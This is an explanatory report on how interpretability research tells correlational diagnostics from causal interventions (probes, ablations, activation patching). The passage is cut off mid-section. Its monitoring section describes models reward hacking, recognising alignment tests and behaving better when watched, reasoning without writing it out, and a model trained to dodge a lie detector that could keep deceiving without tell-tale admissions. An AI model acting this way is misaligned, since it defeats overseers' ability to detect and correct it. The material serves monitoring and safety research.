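# Correlational diagnostics and causal interventions as evidence for mechanisms in neural networks

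## Diagnostics, interventions and the claims they support

Researchers who look inside a neural network as it trains often find some quantity that rises along with an ability. For example, as a language model gets better at repeating a name from earlier in a text, one small part of the model may start to respond to repeated names. That part may produce the ability or only accompany it. An engineer can use either kind of part as an early warning of the ability, but removing or explaining the ability requires finding the part that produces it.

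*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of how a model computes its output through its weights and its activations (the numbers its parts produce while it processes an input). The field uses two kinds of evidence, diagnostics and interventions. A diagnostic is a measurement that leaves the network unchanged, often repeated at many points in training. In an intervention, the researcher deliberately changes activations, weights or training to see what follows.

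### Inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 96 in the language model GPT-3 and 12 in GPT-2 small. A matrix then converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores give the probabilities for the next token.

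A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and writes back into it. For layer $\ell$,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

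where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part of the layer has made its addition. At any depth, then, the stream equals the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can single one out and take it away.

The MLP part (for multi-layer perceptron, a block of neurons) works on each position in the text separately. The attention part moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads side by side, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small and so 144 in all. For the token at position $i$, a head gives every position $j$ up to $i$ a weight $a_{ij}$, with the weights summing to one, and adds

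$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

to the stream, in the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that the head acquires in training. The weights settle where the head takes information from. The matrices settle what it takes and how it writes the result. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separable, and this has a consequence for evidence: a head can put all its attention in the right place and still write something that no later layer uses. A picture of attention weights cannot reveal that.

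A component is any part of the network that a researcher can single out, such as a head, a layer, a neuron or a direction in activation space.

Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, and developers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, along the way. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) lists 154 checkpoints from a single run of the open model Pythia-1.4B: the untrained network at step 0, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Because of the gaps between checkpoints, the series can't show which of two changes came first if both occurred between steps 512 and 1,000. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares the order in which skills appear, using models chosen partly for their closely spaced checkpoints.

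### Diagnostics, probes, ablations and patches

A diagnostic can be as simple as the average attention that one head gives to one position. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) uses a more elaborate one. It takes 2,000 sentences in which the model must choose between two names, and projects the residual stream after each layer onto the direction that separates the right name from the wrong one. This measures how strongly the model favours the right name at each layer. The paper applies the diagnostic to checkpoints of four Pythia models. It classes these findings as association because the analysis did not intervene on training, and warns that checkpoints with good accuracy may not all perform the same computation.

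A probe is a small classifier. The researcher collects activations from one place in the network, labels each with some property of the input (whether the sentence is positive or negative, for instance) and trains the classifier to recover the label. If it succeeds on inputs it wasn't trained on, the information is present at that place, though the network may not use it.

In an ablation, the researcher removes a component's contribution during a run and measures how much worse the network performs. To remove it, the researcher can set the component's output to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input. The choice matters because zero may be a value the component never normally produces, and Ferrando and colleagues caution that such an unnatural activation can undermine the analysis.

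Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher runs the model on a prompt whose answer is "France" and saves the output of one MLP block. The researcher then runs the model on a prompt whose answer is "Italy", replaces the same block's output with the saved one, and lets the later layers continue from there. If the answer changes to "France", the saved output carried enough information to change the answer.

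Ablations and patches alter a single run of a network without changing its weights. Researchers can also remove a kind of text from the training data, or change what the training rewards, and retrain the network from scratch. This takes far more compute, but it can provide evidence about where a structure comes from, a question that changes to a finished network cannot settle.

### Three ways to get the same curve

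In an invented example, a researcher trains a small two-layer transformer on recipe pages and tests it on ingredient lists that start again. After "flour, sugar, eggs, flour", the right continuation is "sugar". At each checkpoint, the researcher records the model's accuracy on these lists and the share of attention that one second-layer head gives to the word after the earlier "flour".

| Training step | Share of the head's attention | Accuracy |
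|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 3% |
| 2,000 | 0.58 | 66% |
| 3,000 | 0.74 | 85% |

At least three histories would give these numbers.

The head may produce the ability. It attends to the earlier "sugar" and adds a vector to the residual stream that raises the score of "sugar" as the next word. Setting its output to zero at step 3,000 reduces accuracy from 85% to about 3%.

Alternatively, the training signal for the ability may also produce the structure. In that case, each wrong guess in a repeated list corrects all the weights at once. These corrections build a first-layer head that marks each position with the word before it, and two second-layer heads come to depend on those marks. One of the two does the copying. The other, the measured head, has the same attention pattern but barely affects the model's output, and zeroing it lowers accuracy from 85% to 84%.

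Alternatively, a third factor could drive both changes. After step 1,000, the training text happens to enter a run of pages that print their instructions twice. This repetition trains the measured head to attend to whatever followed an earlier copy. It also makes the pair "flour, sugar" far more frequent, and the MLP blocks memorise it. Because the test lists are ordinary recipes, the model can pass using memorised pairs, so zeroing the head changes almost nothing, as before.

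The ablation identifies the case in which the head produces the behavior, although other components sometimes compensate for a missing one and hide a real contribution. It cannot distinguish between the shared training signal and the doubled pages as explanations. To do that, the researcher has to change training, for instance by excluding errors on ingredient lists from the training signal. The head's attention pattern then fails to form if those errors shaped it, but still forms if the doubled instructions did.

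The head in the example is an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that how often and how reliably pairs of adjacent tokens repeat in the training data strongly affects whether such heads form. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) studied a task of in-context learning, in which a model improves its predictions from material in its input without changing its weights. Repetition within the training sequences made the ability emerge up to four times sooner, even though the test sequences contained no repetition. The paper attributes this to the induction head forming earlier. Repeated text can therefore make an ability emerge sooner and also help the head form, so a plot of one against the other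 would look the same whether or not the ability depended on the head.

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra, who studies how networks change during training, warns that some structures in a trained network may be like the human tailbone, having had a function early in training and lost it later. Quanta Magazine reported the same warning from her in 2025. Her essay also notes that words that are close in a sentence's grammatical structure tend to have similar vectors inside a language model. This similarity could be a representation of grammar, but frequency alone might account for it, since pairs such as "football match" also often occur together.

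### Five grades of claim

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) grades claims about a component on a five-level scale, from correlation up to mechanistic role. The scale applies to any study of this kind, whatever its method.

| Grade | What it needs | In the recipe example |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | A measurement that moves with the ability across inputs, checkpoints or networks | Attention share and accuracy rise together |
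| Decodability | A probe that recovers the relevant variable on fresh inputs | A probe reads the correct next ingredient off the head's output |
| Intervention effect | A change to the component that shifts the behaviour on fresh data, by more than the same change to comparable components | Zeroing this head costs more accuracy than zeroing others in its layer |
| Specific causal contribution | Evidence that the effect falls on this ability and is not general damage | List copying suffers and unrelated tasks do not |
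| Mechanistic role | An account of what the component computes, with interventions that bear it out | Patching in the head's output from a list with "salt" second turns the answer into "salt" |

Huang's evidence on five heads of GPT-2 small showed only an intervention effect, because the test of specificity did not hold up. Showing that the heads have a mechanistic role would have required further work, such as patching or a study of how their effect depends on the input.

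The large step is from decodability to an intervention effect, because it requires changing the network rather than only measuring it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) separates association from intervention at the same point, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. But interventions can also mislead. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) sets out a similar chain, in which a variable can be present in a network, attributable to certain components, open to perturbation, or causally used, and none of these implies the next. Disrupting a component may change the output only because the component matters for fluent text of any kind. An activation patched in from another run may move the output somewhat, whatever it represents. Eftekharizadeh also treats a claim that fails its control as "not established" rather than false,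 because the network might use the variable by a route that the experiment did not touch.

Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions and images of the Golden Gate Bridge and reaches its strongest values only for that bridge. This is a very selective correlation. They then held the direction at ten times its normal maximum, and when someone asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, conclude that the direction is a causal lever that the system exploits in generating its output. The word "lever" seems right for what the experiment shows, which is an intervention effect. It is harder to tell how far the model's ordinary statements about the bridge depend on the direction, because the experiment set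 it far outside its usual range.

### What counts as a mechanism

The top grade depends on the word "mechanistic", which researchers use loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses. In the narrow technical sense, research must discover causal mechanisms inside the network. In the broad technical sense, any description of a model's activations or weights qualifies. The two cultural uses refer either to work from a particular research community with roots in AI safety or to the whole field of interpretability. A paper can therefore be called mechanistic even if it reports no evidence stronger than a correlation.

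This report uses "mechanism" in the narrow causal sense. Saphra and Wiegreffe define a causal mechanism as a function with law-like regularity that turns some variables (the causes) into others (the effects), where at least some of the variables in a neural network lie between input and output. Their example is a model that continues "ABABA" with "B" because some heads search for the previous "A" and others attend to the token after it. A correlation between a head's activity and such inputs would not qualify as a mechanism, nor would a purely behavioural test, which involves no internal variables.

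Some researchers also require a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads alone don't meet that standard, because an explanation would also have to cover how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to an earlier "B" to predicting one. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that few have adopted this stricter definition, and it would rule out most early work in the field. A mechanism in the narrow sense can be one part of the path, provided that the claim covers only that part.

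### Three views of the evidence

Researchers disagree about what a claim of mechanism requires. One view is that a diagnostic is trustworthy if it predicts what networks do in new conditions. For example, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that a certain kind of attention head reliably signals how a small model will generalise. Another view is that observation alone cannot support a causal claim. As Saphra put it in The Gradient, "Causal claims require interventions!" A third view is that even an intervention supports a causal conclusion only under assumptions that researchers ought to state. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten papers in the field and found that none had a section devoted to such assumptions.

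## The case for relying on diagnostics

People who rely on diagnostics treat prediction as the test of understanding. If researchers can use a measurement from inside a network to predict what it will do on new kinds of input, they know something about the network. Whether the measured part causes the behavior is a separate question, and many purposes don't require an answer. For example, a falling barometer helps people forecast a storm, even though holding its needle still would not prevent the storm.

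*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* provides the best experimental support for this view, because its researchers made forecasts from a diagnostic and then ran the ablations. The two methods led to different conclusions about the same networks.

### Two rules that agree in training

The researchers trained 270 small transformers to label strings of up to 40 brackets as True or False. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. A network could get every training label right by following either of two rules:

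- The counting rule gives True if $o(n) = c(n)$.
- The nesting rule gives True if $o(n) = c(n)$ and also $o(j) \ge c(j)$ at every position $j$, so that no bracket closes before its partner has opened.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Training |
| `()))` | False | False | Training |
| `())(` | True | False | Test only |

The 1,000 test strings all had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were improperly nested. A network that follows the counting rule labels all of them True, and one that follows the nesting rule labels all of them False. The researchers scored accuracy by the nesting rule, so 100% means the network answered False every time.

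The networks differed in number of layers (one to three), heads per layer, random seed and strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind used in training, but this accuracy did not reveal how differently they classified the test strings. Sixty-six networks labelled every test string True, as the counting rule requires, while 28 labelled at least 90% of them False. Another 18, all with one layer and no weight decay, classified each test string by its first bracket alone.

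### Forecasting the rule from attention

The researchers used only a network's attention on ordinary strings to predict which rule it would follow. Each string ends with a marker where the network gives its answer, and they recorded each head's attention from that marker to every bracket.

Position $j$ is a violation if $o(j) < c(j)$. In `())(`, only the third bracket is a violation, because by then two brackets have closed and only one has opened. A head tracks violations on a string if its attention to every violation is above some threshold and its attention to every other position is below it, or the reverse. A head is hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions.

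Nearly all such heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head always attends more to violations. A sign-matching head attends more to violations if the last bracket in the string is one, and more to the other positions if it isn't. Among networks with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type.

None of the one-layer networks had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with such a head went on to label most test strings as the nesting rule would. Only 68% of the networks that behaved this way had the head, so the forecast missed some networks that evidently follow the nesting rule without showing it in their attention.

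A harder test is whether the heads add anything to what a researcher already knows about how the network was built. The researchers scored each forecast by how often it ranked a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5. On networks held out at random, the hierarchical heads scored 0.85, but depth, width and weight decay alone scored 0.95, so there was no need to look inside the networks. When the researchers instead held out every network with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, the score from these settings fell to 0.54, close to guessing, while the heads still scored 0.73. The diagnostic was therefore useful for kinds of network that the researchers had not yet seen.

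### Heads that work against the rule they accompany

The researchers then forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions, which erases any tracking of violations. Networks with violation-detecting heads became less accurate on the test strings, as expected if those heads help apply the nesting rule. Networks with sign-matching heads became more accurate, so these heads occur alongside the nesting rule but interfere with it. Flattening one head at a time gave the same results with smaller effects, and so did replacing each head's attention with its average pattern.

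Sign-matching heads are probably not leftovers from early training, because weight decay tends to remove unused structure and these heads were more common in models trained with it. The researchers suggest that the heads may be side effects of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

The way the researchers sorted the heads limits what this result shows. The 96% forecast used heads sorted by their behaviour on ordinary strings, but the suppression appeared with heads sorted by their behaviour on the test strings. The two groupings differ because some heads change type between the two sets of strings. When heads were sorted on ordinary strings, flattening either type tended to lower test accuracy, as a causal account would predict. The experiment establishes that a structure can accompany a rule and oppose it, but the structure used for the advance forecast did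 not clearly oppose the rule.

A replication in English separates prediction from causation more cleanly. The researchers analysed 79 six-layer transformers that turn statements into questions. For example, a network must turn "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, since here they are the same word. In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" they differ, and a network that moves the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

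In 59 of the 79 networks, at least one early head gave more than a fifth of its attention to the main auxiliary on at least 80% of ordinary sentences. Of these 59, 76% mostly moved the main auxiliary in the new sentences, accounting for 85% of all the networks that did. Ablating the heads changed accuracy on the new sentences by less than one percentage point and left ordinary accuracy at 100%. The heads' attention therefore helped predict the rule, although the heads made no detectable contribution to it. It helped only modestly, since the percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 networks mostly moved the main auxiliary, and predicting this for every network would have been right 67% of the time.

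### Traces instead of causes

The paper defends its approach by comparing it with genetics. Geneticists learned from correlations that red hair is associated with an unusual response to painkillers, which is useful to know whether or not hair colour affects pain. Intervening can also mislead. Editing a gene with CRISPR can activate p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, so cells with defective p53 are more likely to survive the experiment. A researcher who compares edited with unedited cells may then mistake an effect of defective p53 for an effect of the edited gene. The paper questions whether mechanisms are easier to isolate in a neural network, where the parts also interact in complicated ways.

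Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) lists a similar difficulty among its reasons for giving up on complete reverse-engineering. It concludes that causal interventions don't give clean information, since other components can compensate for a missing one. The bracket networks showed something like this. Flattening all attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the test strings. An ablation study that used only ordinary strings would have found that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

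The comparison with genetics rests on instrumentalism, the view that a theory's job is to predict what people will observe, and that it can do this well even if its entities are only a convenient way of organising the facts. Realists, by contrast, hold that the entities in a successful theory, such as quarks, exist and act on the world. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* is openly instrumentalist. It treats "This network represents nesting" as a statement in a model of the network, justified if it yields correct predictions.

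On this account, training that leads a network to the nesting rule also tends to leave hierarchical heads that track violations, just as an animal leaves footprints that play no part in its walking. The paper claims only to show which rule a network follows, not which parts carry it out. That position seems coherent, and it is consistent with the five grades of claim set out earlier because it doesn't extend to the upper ones. However, it doesn't help someone who wants to remove the nesting rule from a network.

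### A measure that moves before the ability

The bracket study forecasts how a finished network will behave. Other diagnostics are meant to show during training that an ability will emerge. Researchers have hoped to use induction-head scores this way, as well as measures of grokking, a delayed jump from memorising to generalising. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) tested five such measures and found that one, RankMe, gave a clean signal.

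RankMe estimates how many dimensions a network's activations occupy. For each task, Billa ran 200 examples through the network and collected the final layer's activation vectors as the rows of a matrix $H$. The singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ of this matrix measure how far the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. RankMe turns them into shares and takes the exponential of their entropy:

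$$\text{RankMe}(H) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \bar\sigma_i \log \bar\sigma_i\Big), \qquad \bar\sigma_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

If the vectors extend equally along two directions and no others, both shares are 0.5 and RankMe is 2. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, RankMe is about 1.4.

Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once, including copying, sorting and multiplication. For every task at every size, RankMe dropped sharply within about the first 1,000 training steps and then recovered. The low point depended on the task. It was about 2 at all sizes for finding remainders after division, which fits earlier evidence that networks handle remainders by placing numbers around a circle.

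Billa counts a measure as a precursor of an ability if its characteristic change comes earlier in training than the ability. For RankMe, that change is its lowest point in the first 10,000 steps. An ability counts as acquired once the network's accuracy reaches 50% and stays there for three checkpoints in a row. On the three hard tasks (addition, remainders and multiplication) at medium difficulty, RankMe's low point came before the ability in all 54 combinations of task, network size and random seed. Across all three levels of difficulty, an appendix reports a rate of 89% for two of the network sizes.

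The other measures did worse on the smallest network, where Billa compared all five on eight versions of the hard tasks:

| Measure | What it captures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | Dimensions that the activations occupy | Came first in 8 of 8, with a clear fall and recovery |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Sharpest curvature of the training error | Came first in 8 of 8, but swung widely between checkpoints |
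| Gradient covariance rank | Variety of the weight corrections across the training data | Came first in 8 of 8, but noisy |
| Gradient effective rank | Variety of the corrections from single examples | Came first in 3 of 8 |
| Local learning coefficient | Complexity of the error surface near the current weights | Peaked near step 400, then declined with no distinct event |

RankMe gave no advance warning on easy tasks in larger networks. These networks learned to copy, reverse and compare within the first several hundred steps, while RankMe was still falling, so its low point came after they had learned the tasks. Billa concludes that the signal is detectable only if a task is hard for the network.

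The largest test used the open model Pythia-2.8B. Seven standard benchmarks were too easy to show a gap between RankMe's recovery and the rise in accuracy. The gap appeared on a logical deduction task, which requires working out an order in several steps. RankMe for this task reached its floor at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000, but accuracy stayed at 0% up to step 10,000. It was 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. Billa puts the gap at about 49,000 steps, counting from RankMe's recovery to the checkpoint with 24% accuracy.

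This is weaker as a forecast than the figure of 49,000 steps suggests. RankMe collapses early for every task, so the collapse will precede any ability that arrives late, as would any other event near the start of training. To be useful as a forecast, the collapse would have to distinguish abilities that arrive from those that don't. On the smaller Pythia-410M, RankMe for logical deduction also reached its floor at step 32, at nearly the same value, but accuracy peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%. A forecast based on the collapse would have predicted the ability in both models. Early RankMe values also did not predict which of the hard tasks a network would learn first.

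Billa notes that the Pythia result rests on one hard task and that more are needed. He also tried freezing one layer during the collapse, but the resulting delays varied with the random seed, so the intervention was inconclusive. The finding that the geometry of small models predicts that of large ones has better support. Ranking the seven benchmarks by RankMe gave nearly the same order in Pythia-160M as in Pythia-2.8B at 71 of 72 checkpoints, with correlations above 0.92. This is useful to someone planning a large training run, although it uses one diagnostic to predict another and does not establish a link to ability.

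### What a monitor needs

The practical argument for diagnostics starts from monitoring, one of their main uses. A monitor reads a model's activations while the model works and alerts a person or an automatic safeguard when something looks wrong. How good it is depends on the share of bad episodes it catches and the share of harmless ones it flags. A developer can measure both on labelled examples without intervening on the model, and neither depends on whether the model itself uses the information that the monitor reads.

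Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies this approach to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on its task. The paper reports an internal signal that accompanies the cheating, and probes that detect it in real time. Correlation is enough for detection, whether or not the signal causes the cheating. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

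Developers increasingly need such monitors because their other main source of evidence, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of networks' mechanisms, but it now favours work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read activations. Some of this work still needs causal evidence, because the team also investigates why models misbehave.

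Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier, and the main example it gives comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. DeepMind's team stresses that the researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals. The example shows that a safety team can get a valuable result without knowing the mechanism, though it doesn't show that diagnostics suffice, because it involves an intervention.

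Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, come closer to relying only on reading activations. They train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so it does not directly require the descriptions to be true. Still, in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The team confirmed its case studies with independent methods.

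### When the data or the training change

A correlation between a signal and a behaviour may depend on something shared by the conditions in which it was observed, so a change in the data or the training can break it without warning. This is the main objection to relying on diagnostics, and some of the evidence for it comes from studies that support them. A quarter of the sign-matching heads in the bracket networks switched to favouring violations on the new strings. The heads' forecasting score fell from 0.85 to 0.73 for networks with unfamiliar settings. Google DeepMind expected probes built on sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features, to hold up better on new kinds of data than ordinary probes, but they mostly didn't.

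Changes in training can damage a diagnostic more than changes in data, because training may alter the signal the diagnostic relies on. DeepMind's team cites Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once people optimise for it. Their example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. If developers trained a model to avoid setting off such a detector, the model could learn to lie without making the admissions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops.

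Defenders of diagnostics reply that causal findings depend on the data too. In the bracket networks, the effect of flattening attention on ordinary strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effect on the test strings. A researcher who had carefully established what the heads do on ordinary strings would therefore have known little about what they do on the test strings. This is a fair objection to the view that an intervention guarantees that a result will carry over, but it doesn't make correlations any less fragile.

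Their more constructive reply is to test the diagnostic under changed conditions. The bracket study did this by holding out whole combinations of depth and weight decay, and Google DeepMind urges researchers to keep asking how a measure could stop tracking what they care about, and to try it on different data. A diagnostic that passes such tests deserves some trust under changes of the same kind. The reply works less well when a model is trained against the monitor, because earlier models were never under that pressure and the monitor's success on them is weak evidence that it will keep working. A developer in that position needs to know whether the model could keep the behaviour and lose the signal, which is a causal question.

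## The case for requiring interventions

Causal questions of this kind call for experiments, and neural networks are unusually well suited to them. In a drug trial, doctors compare two groups that they try to make alike, because they cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Statisticians call this limitation the fundamental problem of causal inference. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, point out that neural networks do not have this limitation. A researcher can run a network twice on the same sentence, change one internal value in the second run, and compare the outputs.

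The strongest argument for requiring interventions is that they rule out a hidden third factor as the explanation for a difference in output. If researchers change a value inside the network while keeping the weights and input fixed, the original and modified runs differ only in that value and its effects. The experiment often takes no more than one extra run. Researchers who stop at a correlation can't argue, as astronomers can, that they are unable to manipulate what they study.

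This also answers part of the objection from genetics. Unlike a gene-edited cell, a run of a network cannot drop out of the experiment, and the researcher can read every value in it. The rest of the objection holds, because other components can compensate for a missing one.

Observation alone can mislead in ways that an intervention would expose. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that attention patterns are often misleading. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) accepts probes and attention visualizations as clues, but counts an explanation as mechanistic only if interventions can test it.

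A researcher who can set any value still has to decide which value to set, and the result depends on the choice.

### What to put in place of a component

Suppose a head outputs a single number, which is 5.3 on sentences that repeat the name John, 4.7 on sentences that repeat Mary, and 5 on average. A researcher can ablate the head on a John sentence in three ways.

| Ablation | New value | Effect on what later layers receive |
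|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Loses the signal of 0.3 and also the constant 5 |
| Mean | 5 | Loses the signal and keeps the constant |
| Resample, using a Mary sentence | 4.7 | Keeps the constant and receives the opposite signal |

Zero ablation can hurt a model's performance for reasons unrelated to how it handles names, because later layers may rely on the constant part of the output it removes. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero ablation gave noisy results, and they suspected this was why.

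Mean ablation avoids this problem, but it requires the researcher to choose which inputs to average over. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one of two names appears twice. Because all of these sentences repeat a name, averaging over them would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each sentence template to keep the grammar constant.

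An average may still be a value that the component never produces, as in the invented example, where no sentence gives exactly 5. Resample ablation replaces the component's value with its value on another input, so the new value is one the component does produce. But that value may never occur together with the values in the rest of the network, which is processing a different sentence.

### Activation patching, step by step

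Resample ablation is one form of activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain the technique in *How to use and interpret activation patching* by asking which parts of a model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The procedure has five steps, shown here with invented numbers.

1. **Clean run.** The researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and saves its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", which changes the landmark and leaves the rest of the prompt alone.
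3. **Site.** The researcher chooses which activation to copy, such as the output of one MLP block at the last word of the landmark's name.
4. **Metric.** The researcher chooses a number that captures the behaviour. A common choice is the logit difference, the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris". (Logits are the scores that the model turns into probabilities.) Here it is 3 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run.
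5. **Patched run.** The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt again, overwrites the chosen activation with the saved one, and lets the later layers compute as usual. The logit difference is now 2.

The recovery score is the share of the gap between the two original runs that the patch closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75.$$

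A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Zhao notes that a score can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, because a patch may move the model away from the clean behaviour or overshoot it. The score means little if the clean and corrupted runs barely differ, because its denominator is then close to zero.

The same patch can score higher or lower under another metric. A logit difference of 3 makes "Rome" about 20 times as probable as "Paris". If these were the only two possible answers, the probability of "Rome" would be 95% in the clean run, 27% in the corrupted run and 88% in the patched run. Recovery would then be about 0.9. If we count only whether the model prefers the right city, recovery is 1.

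*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and these additions carry over almost directly to the logits, so a component that adds 2 to a logit does so regardless of what the other components contribute. The same addition could raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the initial probability.

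Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can also raise the logit difference merely by damaging the model, because the damage can remove the model's bias toward the wrong answer. In the example, a patch that made the two cities' scores equal would move the logit difference from −1 to 0, a recovery of 0.25, without supplying any information about Rome. Researchers can catch this by checking each city's score separately.

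Patching is more selective than ablation because the researcher chooses how the two prompts differ. If the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in", copying activations from "The Louvre is in" locates parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while copying them from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates parts that register the language. Neither comparison will find a component that detects only that a place should come next, because that is true of all three prompts.

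### Restoring a value and corrupting one

Patching from the clean run into the corrupted run, called denoising, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour. Patching from the corrupted run into the clean run, called noising, tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give opposite results for the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with a component C that depends on two earlier components, A and B.

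| How C works | Restoring A alone | Corrupting A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The behaviour disappears |
| C needs either A or B | The behaviour returns | No effect, because B is still intact |

"Sufficient" also has a weaker meaning here than it might seem. In another of their examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved value already includes the effect of the head's output, but restoring the head alone does not. Corrupting components one at a time identifies both the head and the neuron, along with the original vectors for the two words.

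A researcher who patches in only one direction can miss part of a mechanism, so the claim that a component is "causally important" is incomplete unless it specifies the direction of the patch.

### Two heads with equally concentrated attention

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows what an intervention can add to a measurement in a different type of network. TabPFN-2.5 is a transformer that takes table rows with known answers and a row without one, and predicts the missing answer in a single run. The study examined the attention heads that move information between the columns of a row, of which the model has three in each of its 18 layers. In the first set of tables, the answer was $ab + c$, with the three inputs drawn at random.

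They measured how concentrated each head's attention was with normalised entropy. If a head divides its attention among $F$ positions in shares $a_1, \ldots, a_F$, this is

$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\log F}\sum_{k=1}^{F} a_k \log a_k,$$

averaged over many rows. It is 0 if all the attention goes to one position and 1 if the head spreads it evenly. These tables have four positions, so a head that gives about 94% of its attention to one of them and divides the rest equally scores roughly 0.22.

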